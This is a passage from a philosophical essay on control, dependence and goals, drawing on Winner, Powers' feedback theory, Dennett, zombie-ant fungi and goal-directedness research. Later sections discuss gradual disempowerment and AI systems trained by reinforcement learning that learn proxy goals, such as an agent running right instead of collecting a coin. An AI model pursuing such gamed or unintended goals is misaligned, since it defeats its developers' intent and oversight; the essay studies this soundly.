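Winner thought people rarely use large technical systems the way they are ordinarily thought to use tools, which is to start with a goal, pick a tool that suits it, use the tool and check the result against the goal. Most people only consume such a system's products and have no part in choosing its purpose or design. Their general goals also turn into demands for particular products. A wish to get around becomes a wish for a car, and a wish to talk to distant friends becomes a need for a telephone and the network that makes it work.

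Standards that make sense for machines can also spread to the rest of life. Winner's example is speed-reading, whose teachers measured success by how many words a person could read and understand per minute. A reader who stops to think about a sentence scores badly, although thinking may be the reason for reading.

In another example, American college entrance exams did not ask students to write because computers could score only marks in boxes. Students spent much of their final year practising for the tests, and teachers had less reason to teach writing. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the College Board did not test it.

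Emerson's theory helps explain both cases. Students depended on the exam because colleges used it to decide whom to admit, so the Board's choices affected what they studied. The Board could have added an essay, and people could complain to it if it refused. By contrast, nobody at a publishing house or a college could demand that adults read faster. These adults had picked up a standard that was common elsewhere. Reverse adaptation can therefore happen with or without someone in a position of power.

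Winner claims that people's relationship with technology is no longer as simple as they imagine, although people still want things and make decisions at every stage. He also thinks people can lose freedom without anyone restraining them, if they rely on food, transport and communication systems to which they have no ready alternative. This uses "freedom" more broadly than Rousseau did when he separated dependence on things from dependence on people. It fits better with Rousseau's account of history, which Winner also cites. In that account, when some men began to smelt iron, others had to grow food for them, and each group came to need the other.

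One difficulty with Winner's complaint about reverse adaptation is that people's goals have always changed with what is available, often for the better. The invention of the piano, for example, led people to want to play it. To show that an adjustment is bad, Winner needs more than the fact that a tool came first. The exam is a convincing case because teachers still valued the ability to write and could compare the result with it. The danger is greater if the old goal disappears so completely that nobody misses it. That would resemble Emerson's cost reduction, since the loss would stop hurting even though nobody had regained what they lost.

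### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

The change from 90 to 30 in the translation example is based on the assumption that people get worse at things a machine does for them. A study of doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies gives some evidence for this. In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

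Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four centres that had introduced an AI tool to help detect adenomas. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool on 1,443 patients, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

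According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true decline could be slight or very large. Adenomas are also more common in men and older people, so a change in the patient mix could have produced a false result. When the researchers adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the doctors' exposure to AI.

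This is a worrying result, but other things may have changed at the four centres over the same months. According to Scimex, the researchers stressed the limits of an observational study and called for more research. It is also unclear why the rate fell. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the results surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. There is also contrary evidence. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal for computer-assisted colonoscopy.

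Even if the Polish doctors did lose skill, they should not necessarily give up the tool. Many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. Patients may be better off than before when the tool is working and worse off when it is broken. In the same way, the translation company can get good translations every month and still have more to lose each year.

The doctors' lost skill would give power to anyone able to exploit it, such as a firm that sold the only good detection tool and wanted to raise its price. The detection rates don't show that any firm was in that position or that the software was steering the doctors.

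Losing a skill also differs from *deference*, which means accepting a machine's answer over one's own judgement. A doctor might still be able to spot adenomas but stop looking carefully because the software will probably mark them. The Polish figures don't show which happened, because doctors would miss more growths once the tool was gone whether they had lost the skill or got out of the habit of looking carefully. Researchers could test for deference more directly by giving doctors software that was sometimes wrong and seeing how often they followed it.

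Deference would not prove control either. A driver who trusts a faulty road sign may go the wrong way, but nothing stops him from ignoring the sign, and it will not do anything to him if he does. Deference does make it easier for anyone who can choose what the sign displays to control people. A company that wanted doctors to order more of its treatments would have much more success with doctors who never questioned its software. In Lazar's terms, it could then affect their beliefs without threatening them with any loss.

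### When institutions stop needing people

The danger discussed so far is that people come to need machines too much. Emerson's equations suggest that people can also lose power when someone else needs them less.

Emerson illustrates this with two children who have only each other to play with. They are equally dependent, and they tend to make fair rules, such as taking turns. Then a new child moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know one of them, A, but not the other, B. A now has someone else to play with and needs B less, while B needs A as much as ever. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, and that B will say "yes" to A's suggestions more often. The children need not understand what is happening, and the newcomer has no wish to harm B and may not know that B exists.

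A machine could have the same effect as the new child. Suppose an employer would lose 80 if a worker left, because the work would stop. The employer then buys a machine that can do most of the job, and would now lose only 10. The worker needs the wage just as much, so the employer has the same power over the worker as before, but the worker has far less power over the employer. A threat to quit that might once have won a pay rise is now unlikely to work.

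Forming a union is a good remedy when an employer can replace any one worker but not the whole workforce. It helps much less if machines can replace everyone at once, because a strike puts pressure on an employer only by stopping work the employer needs.

Citizens could lose influence over their governments in a similar way. A government that needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army has to keep enough of them willing to do so. If it could raise money from automated industries and use machines for administration and defence, it would have less to fear from their refusal. Writers on AI call a slow loss of influence like this *gradual disempowerment*. It could occur even if no machine sought power and every minister and employer involved was only trying to save money.

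Winner argued that optimists confused interdependence with mere dependence when they said modern technology was bringing people closer together by making everyone depend on everyone else. A household may be unable to manage without the electricity company, but losing that household would barely affect the company. He thought large technical systems usually had a centre that many people depended on but that did not depend on any one of them.

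This argument covers only leverage, but other things also protect people. A government that doesn't need its citizens' help may still respect their rights because officials believe in those rights or because courts enforce them. A child who has found new friends may still treat an old one well. But if B has only A's goodwill to rely on, B is in the same position as the slave of a kind master. Courts and elections protect people better than goodwill does, provided that those who run them can still make a government obey.

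Machines may also make people less dependent on institutions. If automation made food and housing so cheap that workers could live comfortably on very little, losing a job would do them less harm, and their employer would have less power. Lazar mentions that language models could also help people who cannot afford professional expertise, if the models prove reliable enough. A tenant who can get good legal advice at home needs a lawyer less and may be harder for a landlord to intimidate. Whether people gain or lose power therefore depends on how quickly each side finds substitutes for the other. An employer gains power over its workers if it replaces them before they have another way to live, but they can turn down a bad job if cheap food and housing come first.

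## What is control, and how does it differ from causing and influencing?

Controlling what people do differs from having power over them and from causing what they do. An employer who could easily replace a worker has power over that worker, but may take no interest in how the worker spends the morning. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) that causation and control differ, using ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples.

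Someone who fires a bullet causes its path but can't change it afterwards. If a gust of wind pushes the bullet to the left, it lands to the left. A guided missile obeys the same physics, and every movement of its fins has a cause. But when the wind pushes the missile left, its guidance system detects the drift and steers it back to the right, so the wind changes how the fins move but has little effect on where the missile lands.

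Dennett was writing about free will, which he understood as an ability to control oneself. The past cannot detect that someone has strayed from a course and push them back, so it does not control people even if it causes everything they do, though some people fear that it must. Many complaints about technology similarly confuse causing with controlling. Cars led people to live further from their work, but they do nothing to make a family leave again if it moves back to the middle of town.

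### The parts of a feedback loop

William Powers was a control engineer who worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War, according to The Psychologist, and then spent decades applying the same ideas to animals and people. In *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) describes a man whose job is to keep the steam pressure in a factory at 327 pounds per square inch. He watches a gauge with one hand on a valve wheel, and turns the wheel one way when the gauge reads 328 and the other way when it reads 326. Because the factory keeps drawing different amounts of steam, he can rarely leave the wheel alone.

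The pressure is the *controlled variable*, and the gauge is the *sensor*. The right reading, 327, is the *reference value*. The man has to remember it because the gauge shows only the current pressure. The production manager can change the reference value with a phone call. The man makes a *comparison* between the gauge reading and the reference value, then takes an *action* by turning the wheel. The *disturbance* is everything else that would change the pressure, such as the factory's demand for steam. He doesn't have to know why the pressure fell, or even that the wheel works by changing the draught in a furnace.

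To replace him with a machine, engineers had to build each of these parts. One voltage represented the pressure and another represented the right reading. A circuit subtracted one from the other, and a motor turned the valve until the difference was zero. In Powers's account, the man no longer had to do this drudgery, but he also lost his job.

Engineers call this arrangement a *closed loop*, because each action changes the reading on which the next action depends. Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, contrasts it with an ordinary toaster, which heats bread until a timer runs out, however dark the bread gets. A toaster that checked the bread's colour and stopped when it was dark enough would be a closed loop.

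### A room and a warehouse worker

A little algebra shows how much difference the loop makes. Let *y* be the temperature of a room and *d* the temperature it would have with the heating off. If the heater adds *u* degrees, then

y = d + u

Let *r* be the reference value, and suppose that the heater works harder the further the room is below it:

u = K(r − y)

Engineers call *K* the *gain*. Here it is the number of degrees of heating that the heater supplies for each degree by which the room is too cold. Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = d + Kr − Ky. Adding Ky to both sides and dividing by 1 + K gives

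y = (d + Kr)/(1 + K)

Suppose the reference value is 20 degrees and the gain is 9. If the room would be at 10 degrees without heating, the heater brings it to (10 + 180)/10 = 19. If a cold night then lowers the unheated temperature to 0, the room settles at (0 + 180)/10 = 18. The disturbance was 10 degrees, but the room cooled by only 1 because the heater's contribution rose from 9 degrees to 18. A heater that always added 9 degrees would have let the room fall from 19 to 9.

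The room never reaches 20 because this kind of heater would give no heat if there were no error. Raising the gain brings the room closer. With a gain of 18, it would settle at about 18.9 on the cold night, and the heater would add about 18.9 degrees instead of 18. Powers points out that doubling a control system's sensitivity nearly halves the error but hardly changes the action. He estimated that people in his experiments typically had a gain of at least 30, so they cancelled all but about 3% of a disturbance.

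Powers (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, identifies the reference signal and the disturbance as the loop's two independent variables. With a gain of 9, raising the reference value by one degree warms the room by 0.9 degrees, while a one-degree rise in the disturbance, the temperature the room would have without heating, warms it by only 0.1. Powers, who had repaired gun-pointing systems during the war, also describes a more dramatic case. The gun barrel feels as rigid as concrete to someone pushing down on it, but the operator can swing it about by turning a small knob that changes the reference value.

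A system might press a warehouse worker to pick 100 items an hour. Left alone, the worker would pick 60. The system counts the items and sends warnings that become more serious as the pace falls further below 100, with a gain of 4. The formula gives an actual pace of (60 + 400)/5 = 92. If the worker gets tired and would pick only 50 items if left alone, the actual pace falls only to 90. The system makes up most of the drop by getting 40 extra items an hour from the worker instead of 32.

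The formula treats the worker like a room being heated, but a warning speeds people up only if they understand it and care about the threatened consequence. The gain therefore depends on the worker as well as the system. Someone with another job lined up might respond so weakly that the gain was only 1, and would then pick 80 items an hour.

People can also resist. Suppose the warnings make the worker so angry that each item of shortfall lowers the pace by half an item. Then y = 60 − 0.5(100 − y), which gives a pace of 20. The warnings have increased the shortfall from 40 items to 80. Engineers call this *positive feedback*, because the action adds to the error. A less angry worker could scan the same items twice. If the system counts scans, this will bring the count up to the target, but the warehouse will ship no more than before.

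Above all, a worker, unlike a room, can leave. A worker who quits picks nothing, however high the gain. The formula also describes only the state the system settles into. A real system that relied on hour-old figures could keep threatening someone who had already sped up, and months of pressure could exhaust the worker and lower the pace they would keep without it.

### How to test for control

To find out whether something controls a variable, Powers proposed disturbing the variable and seeing whether anything counteracts the disturbance. He called this the test for the controlled variable. An investigator first works out how far the disturbance would move the variable if nothing resisted. If opening a window should cool a room by ten degrees but cools it by only one, something is probably controlling the temperature. The investigator then identifies the controller and checks whether covering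 its sensor stops the control.

Doctors do nearly this when they test for diabetes by giving a patient a sugary drink and measuring blood sugar a couple of hours later. As The Psychologist explains, a sugary meal is a disturbance to the blood sugar level that the body is keeping steady. A healthy body brings the level back down, but the body of someone with type 1 diabetes does not, which is why the woman with the insulin pump needed the pump.

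Covering the sensor or cutting the power matters because some things stay put without anything controlling them. A boulder resists a push because it is heavy. Powers's gun barrel seems just as immovable, but it would drop at once if someone switched off the motor. Nothing controls a marble in a bowl either, although it rolls back to the bottom after a push and so seems to correct its position. Nothing in the bowl senses where the marble is, and it rolls back only with the energy the push gave it.

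Two alarm clocks show how control differs from influence. The first rings at seven and makes the same noise every day. It influences when its owner gets up, but after a late night the owner may sleep more deeply and not hear it. The second gets louder until a mat beside the bed registers the owner's weight. After a late night it rings for longer and more loudly, so the owner still gets up at about seven. As long as the owner keeps using it, the second alarm controls when the owner gets up, even though the owner set it.

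It also gives a clearer answer about the kindly master. A heater in a room that is already warm enough does nothing, but it still controls the temperature because it would come on if the room cooled. A master who never interferes might be similar. If his slaves avoid politics and he would punish them for taking it up, he controls that part of their lives without doing anything. If he would tolerate anything they did, he controls nothing, although in Pettit's terms he still dominates them because he could interfere. Someone who watched the household only while the slaves avoided politics could not tell these two masters apart.

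Someone who watches without disturbing anything can even mistake which animal is in control. Powers imagines a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns to follow a bug. The bird is controlling what it sees, and the bug is a disturbance. If someone gently held the bird's head still, the bird would strain to get the bug back into the middle of its view, while the bug would do nothing about it. Without this test, an observer might think the bug controls the bird, because the head moves exactly as the bug does.

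A phone user who looks up at every buzz may be in the same position as the bird. The buzz influences where they look, but they may be controlling something of their own, such as how long their friends wait for a reply. Testing whether the phone also controls them would require stopping them from looking for a few days. If the buzzes went on as before, the phone was only influencing them. If an app sent more and more alerts until they came back, and fewer once they had, it would meet the test for control.

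A negative result is weaker evidence, because a small or brief disturbance could fail to reveal control that exists. A manager, for example, may ignore one slow morning but not a slow week. A very large disturbance could overwhelm the control, as when a storm takes the roof off a heated house. Powers allowed for this by defining control as holding a variable steady against any *normal* disturbance.

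### Controlling something that has aims of its own

In a foreword to Powers's papers, the psychologist Richard Marken writes that living control systems "control and cannot be controlled". That would mean that no machine can control a person, but also that no slaveholder has ever controlled one.

The argument behind the slogan is stronger than the slogan itself. In a typical laboratory task, an experimenter asks someone to keep a pointer on a mark. Powers observes that if the person chose to hold it an inch to one side instead, the experimenter could only stop and persuade them to aim at the mark. Nobody can directly set the reference value in another person's head, the way the gun's operator sets the gun's by turning a knob.

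But people can get around this obstacle, as one of Powers's own examples helps to show. A caged animal must press a lever a certain number of times to get each food pellet. Powers treats the animal as controlling its food supply. If it wants 10 pellets an hour and each takes 5 presses, it will press 50 times an hour. If each takes 20 presses, it will press 200 times. If the experimenter then drops 4 free pellets an hour into the dish, the animal will work only for the other 6, and it will stop pressing when all 10 are free. Powers reports that this fits what experimenters have seen.

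The animal therefore controls its food. But an experimenter who wanted exactly 100 presses an hour could watch the counter and require 10 presses per pellet, then change that number whenever the animal's appetite changed. The experimenter would control the pressing without changing the animal's aims, by using its efforts to get what it wants. An employer who adjusts piece rates to keep output steady does the same to people. Free pellets would undermine this control, as another source of income would for workers, because the animal would no longer depend on the lever, nor the workers on the piece rate.

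In a 1988 note, Powers explained why organisms usually control their surroundings and not the reverse. Each affects the other, but an organism amplifies small errors into large actions, as when a driver senses a slight drift and turns a heavy car, while a passive environment does not. His equations also show that if both sides amplify strongly, each can control the other's output. A hammer or a bridge is passive in this sense, but a system that threatens someone's income over a shortfall of eight items is not. We therefore can't conclude that such a system is unable to control people just because tools don't control their users.

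In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) dispute Watson and Brezovec's view that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system, never control it, because it works by its own internal logic. They reply that the alternatives Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, are very close to control. If a government observes an economy and acts in ways that reliably bring it nearer to what the government wants, it has imperfect but real control. This seems right, and without the word "control" it would be harder to distinguish a government that can steer an economy from one that can't.

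Dennett argues that anyone who wants to avoid becoming another's puppet needs to keep their thinking private. In the loop, a controller has to sense the thing it controls, so controlling what people think is much harder if those people can keep their thoughts to themselves.

### Definitions that ask for more

Philosophers have often built wants or intentions into the definition of control. Gentry quotes a well-known definition from *Elbow Room*, Dennett's earlier book on free will. On that definition, A controls B if and only if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. If A wants B in some state but cannot put it there, A's control is incomplete to that extent.

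This adds a choice of states. A heater fixed at 20 degrees can hold a room at 20 but cannot make it 15, whereas a person with an adjustable dial can choose either. The restriction to normal states keeps the demand reasonable, since nobody would say that a manager lacked control of a worker just because the worker couldn't pick a thousand items an hour. But the manager of the imagined warehouse could get more than 92 items an hour, since entering a target of 110 would bring the worker to (60 + 440)/5 = 100.

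Dennett's definition also leaves out correction. By this definition, someone at a light switch controls the lamp because they can put it into either of its normal states, on or off. The switch does nothing if the bulb fails, and nobody has to check the lamp. The word "can" makes the definition broader still, since a person who could turn off the lamp but never does still controls it. This is close to Pettit's standby control.

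In Dennett's definition of control, only the word "wants" seems to imply a mind. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), complained that Dennett was not concrete enough and showed how to define "can" for simple machines. One machine can put another into a certain state if some sequence of its output signals would do so, even if it never sends that sequence. "Wants" then specifies which of the possible states A is after. Gentry notes that Dennett did not mean only human wants and suggests speaking of goals, though this leaves open whether a controller needs goals at all.

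*The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) ties control more closely to the mind. On this account, agents exercise control when they use their behaviour to serve *motivational states*, such as desires and intentions. A motivational state must represent an outcome and be able to help bring it about in the right way. The more closely the behaviour matches what the agent intended, the more control the agent exercises.

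A lucky success is not enough for control. In one of Shepherd's examples, a hopeless baseball player called Frankie shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run. He did what he intended, but he could not do it again if the ball came in an inch higher. Control requires what Shepherd calls flexible repeatability, and one can measure control by how often an agent would succeed across many slightly different situations. If Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 such situations, hits it 11 times and lands within an inch of it 46 times, those figures describe how much control he has.

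The feedback definition already includes much of this. The room's formula gives the temperature for every value of the disturbance, so it too describes what would happen in many different situations. The definition also excludes Frankie, since nothing in his blind swing corrected for where the ball was. It excludes another of Shepherd's cases, in which a philosopher means to knock over a glass, but the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and he knocks it over by accident.

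The two accounts differ about Bill's dart, which nobody can correct once it has left his hand. On the feedback definition, the dart is then out of control, like a bullet, although feedback may have guided his arm. On Shepherd's account, Bill can control where it lands if he is good enough at darts. The accounts also differ about blood sugar. On the feedback definition, a healthy body controls its blood sugar because it corrects departures from a normal level. On Shepherd's account, this is not control, because people have no intention about their blood sugar and may never have heard of it.

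*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the same distinction when discussing how people control their own actions. Someone who raises an arm on purpose would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it in similar circumstances with the intention. Digestion and reflexes do not depend on mental states in this way. But a room's temperature depends on a heater's setting in the same way. If the setting in the first example had been 15 instead of 20, the room would have been at 14.5 degrees instead of 19. The heater fails only the requirement that a mental state make the difference.

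Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so a controller must be able to decide what to aim for. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, so humanity does not control the sunrise. They do not require consciousness. Under their definition, a heater with a fixed setting is something a controller uses, not a controller.

Shepherd's account requires a controller to have states that represent an outcome and move the controller towards it. This would somewhat support the common reply that machines cannot enslave anyone. But anyone who relies on the account must also show that enslaving people requires this richer kind of control, because a warehouse system that met only the feedback definition would still keep the worker at 92 items an hour.

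## Does a controller need goals?

A warehouse system that pushes a picker to pick 100 items an hour has a target, even if the picker never reaches it. Whether the system has a goal depends on what "goal" means, and people who deny that machines have goals could mean several things.

The simplest kind of goal is a *fixed reference value*, such as the 20 degrees set on a thermostat. The thermostat doesn't need to represent a warm room or plan how to produce one. A *represented goal* is an outcome that a system models internally and can plan for. A car's satellite navigation, for example, has a map with the destination marked and works out another route if the driver misses a turning. A *chosen goal* is an end that a system has adopted for itself and could give up. A driver who chose to visit her sister may change her mind on the way, but the navigation system did not choose the destination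 and will not reconsider it.

The claim that machines have no goals is far more plausible if "goals" means chosen goals than if it means reference values. Anyone who argues from this claim that machines cannot control people therefore has to say which kind of goal control requires.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They also wrote a short essay about purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to their work on the device.

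Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as reaching a particular object. They argue that not all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels to have no purpose. A clock is useful, but its hands don't move towards a final position. A gun works just as well when someone fires it at random. But they call some machines, such as a torpedo that homes in on its target, "intrinsically purposeful".

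The torpedo differs because it uses negative feedback, the kind of correction that keeps a heated room near 20 degrees. Rosenblueth and his co-authors argue that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point, though not necessarily throughout. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement once it has begun.

They support the comparison between machines and people with a medical example. Someone who picks up a glass of water decides to drink, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order. In patients with a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects misses a moving target in much the same way.

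Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish behaviour that involves prediction from behaviour that does not. An amoeba moves towards whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The amoeba could manage with something like a reference value, but the cat seems to need a represented goal, since it is running to a spot the mouse has not reached yet. They did not put it like this, because they deliberately studied only an object's inputs and outputs.

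That restriction is a weakness if we want to know whether a torpedo has a goal in the sense that a person does. It matters less for control, because a ship's captain needs to know whether the torpedo will turn when the ship turns and doesn't need to know whether it has an inner life.

### Goals as a way of predicting

Dennett approached goals through prediction. Taking what he called the *intentional stance* towards something means assuming that it has beliefs and desires, working out what it would sensibly do, and seeing whether it does that. Someone playing chess against a computer will predict its moves much better by assuming that it is trying to win than by tracing the current through its circuits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the view, roughly, as the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed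 agent, and that we can say only how well it fits that description.

A thermostat can also be described as having goals and beliefs, but the description adds little. Saying that it "wants 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18" predicts that the heating will come on, but so does a one-line account of how the switch works. No account that short would predict the chess computer's moves.

One objection is that the thermostat's goal belongs to whoever set it. Gentry describes a photographer who wants clear pictures of a race and switches on the camera's autofocus, which adjusts the lens until the runners are sharp. According to Gentry, the photographer controls the autofocus and the autofocus controls the lens, so there is a goal at each level.

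The need for both goals is easier to see when they differ. Suppose a woman wants her house at 20 degrees, sets the dial to 25 by mistake and goes away for the weekend. The house warms to 25 and stays there. We need her wish to explain why she touched the dial, and the dial's setting to explain the temperature.

The objection is right that she is responsible for the bill and can change the setting, but the heating system can still be controlling the temperature. An overseer who drove slaves to meet the owner's quota was also working to someone else's target, and he controlled them. One could reply that the overseer at least decided to obey. That decision matters a great deal for blaming him, but the slaves' day would have gone the same way if he had enforced the quota out of habit. Control therefore does not require a chosen goal.

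### Does a fungus control an ant?

Some fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* change how ants behave before killing them. An infected carpenter ant wanders from its nest, climbs a plant and bites it so firmly that its body stays attached after death. The fungus then grows out of the body and releases spores. In *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011) studied ants that came down from canopy nests in a Thai rainforest and bit the undersides of leaves. They classed such cases as "parasite genomes controlling host behavior".

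These changes benefit the fungus. *Mechanisms behind the Madness*, a review by de Bekker, Beckerson and Elya (2021), explains that healthy ants attack infected nestmates, so an infected ant that strays protects the fungus inside it. Height probably helps the spores spread on the wind. When experimenters moved the dead ants or changed the light, the fungus largely failed to form the structures that produce spores.

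According to a review by de Bekker and colleagues, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* spreads through an infected ant's muscles and does not enter its nervous tissue until the ant is dead. Fungal cells surround the fibres of the jaw muscles and push them apart, which may help to lock the jaws. De Bekker and colleagues also discussed substances the fungus might secrete to change the ant's behaviour, but stressed that nobody had yet proved how any of this worked. Nautilus' *The Bizarre Life Cycle of “Zombie-Ant” Fungus Gets a New Twist* (2026), by contrast, describes the ant as a puppet of a fungus that has invaded its brain.

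In *The First of Us*, Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025) then linked one such substance directly to a change in behaviour. The substance, a very small protein called a peptide, attaches to another protein in nerve cells. Ants injected with it spent longer near pads soaked in citronella oil, which normally repels insects. They also touched other ants with their antennae less often and clustered less with their nestmates. The peptide seems to dull the sense of smell, which ants rely on to communicate, so it could help explain why infected ants drift away from the colony. It does not explain the climb or the bite, although Beckerson and colleagues speculate that an ant with a poor sense of smell might depend more on sight and so head for the light.

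Natural selection can explain why the ant's behaviour suits the fungus, because fungi whose hosts died in good places left more descendants. Nobody suggests that the fungus pictures an ant on a leaf and works towards it. Behaviour can therefore be directed towards an outcome even when nothing represents that outcome.

It is less clear whether the fungus literally controls the ant, because a controller has to correct departures. Suppose a researcher knocked an infected ant off its stem and it climbed up again. Something would be controlling its height, but that might be the ant's own eyes, brain and legs, now directing it toward light instead of food. The fungus would then be like someone who turns a thermostat's dial and walks away. To show that the fungus was correcting the ant's course, the researcher would have to find that it secreted more, or something different, when the ant went off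 course.

The closest evidence so far comes from a laboratory study, *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite*. Biologists grew the fungus beside the brains of different ant species, and it secreted a different mixture of substances for each. It could kill every species they tested, but it changed the behaviour only of those it infects in nature. The fungus evidently responds to the tissue around it, but that is not the same as responding to what the ant does.

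Knudson's *This Freakish Fungus That Turns Ants into Zombies* reports a recent discovery that infected ants in the Amazon consistently bite mosses that already have the fungus living in them. One of the biologists involved, quoted in Nautilus, thinks the manipulation may depend on the plant as well as on the fungus and the ant, which makes it harder still to say what controls the ant.

It is therefore reasonable to say that the fungus controls the ant if "control" means directing behaviour towards a particular outcome. The evidence does not show that the fungus controls the ant in the stricter sense of correcting its behaviour. Either way, the ant dies in a place that suits the fungus, even though the fungus has no mind.

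### Currents and cigarettes

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea also define goal-directedness without mentioning intentions. They look for persistence, which is returning to a course after being knocked off it, and plasticity, which is finding that course from different starting points. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile shows both. It keeps going over stones and even across an experimenter's hand, guided by polarised light from the sky. Beetles wearing shields that blocked their view of the sky could not find their way.

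Babcock and McShea think a moving thing is often directed by something outside it. They compare a swimmer dragged out to sea by a rip current with one who swims out to escape noisy children. On their view, both swimmers move in a goal-directed way, but only the second directs herself. They even count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed.

If this is right, goal-directedness is too common to tell us much about control. This view also seems to conflict with their own requirement of persistence. A rock that lodges on a ledge will stay there. The current can drown the swimmer, but its path doesn't depend on where she is, so it won't turn to follow her if she gets out by swimming sideways.

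Tobacco affects people for much longer. A smoker may plan her whole day around cigarettes, but if she quits, tobacco plants will not produce more nicotine in response. Tobacco even benefits from its effect on people, who grow enormous amounts of it because smokers crave it. Benefiting from an influence is therefore not enough for control. A cigarette company that watches its sales and cuts its prices whenever smokers start to quit comes much closer to control, because its actions depend on whether they are still smoking.

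### Do machines do only what people program them to do?

Unlike rivers and fungi, machines have programmers. People often argue that since a machine does only what someone programmed it to do, any goal it seems to have must be the programmer's. This is a fair description of much traditional software. For example, a programmer might write a rule that sends customers a reminder when a bill is 30 days overdue. Anyone with access to the program can find that line, read it and change the number.

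Developers do not write the behaviour of a language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, in this way. They build a network with billions of numbers, called weights, and use an automatic procedure to adjust them. The network first learns to predict text. Then, in *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and a *grader*, often another program, scores the attempts. The procedure adjusts the weights to make whatever scored well more likely. After many rounds the weights contain some method of getting high scores, but nobody wrote that method down, and it is hard to identify by looking at the numbers.

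Developers choose the tasks and the grader, but more than one method can earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. A game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. Each program had learned something that correlated with the correct answer during training.

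The claim that machines do only what they are programmed to do is true if it means that a machine never departs from its code and weights. But a torpedo can chase a ship without departing from its wiring. As Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out, a system can have a purpose in their sense even if prior causes determine everything it does. If the claim means that machines do only what their makers intended, the program that ignored the coin is a counterexample. That program may only have learned a faulty behavior, though, and it is harder to establish that training has produced a goal.

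### How to look for a goal

One method is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine a mouse on an icy path with a square on either side. It ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

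0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is only 0.30. If someone then moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, the figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is acting for the sake of the cheese. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't blocking the pipe for the sake of anything.

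By this test a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of a trained program, which generally won't adapt to such a change, although the training process would have produced a different program. This supports the objection that a thermostat gets its goal from people, but it does not show that the thermostat fails to control the room while the heater works normally.

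Today's language models are harder to classify. Their weights may stay fixed after training, but they may still act differently when someone tells them that left now means right.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton's method can give opposite answers about the same situation, depending on how the researcher draws the causal diagram. They instead measure how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, which is a numerical version of Dennett's stance.

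Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way for a mouse to pursue cheese as any other. Even when there is cheese, the mouse might be after that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behavior would fit all three descriptions. They conclude that these measures show only how well a researcher's model fits the system.

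Further experiments can settle some of these questions. Offering the mouse bread would help to show whether it wants cheese or just food. Shutting a thermostat's sensor in a drawer would show that the thermostat controls the temperature around the sensor, not the temperature of the room. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a goal can never simply be observed. But a researcher who says which alternatives an experiment has ruled out is still reporting a fact about the system.

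### What training has produced

Language models can certainly pursue goals that people give them, but being able to reach a goal and being directed towards it are different. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the difference. They compare a model's actual performance with the performance it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

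goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

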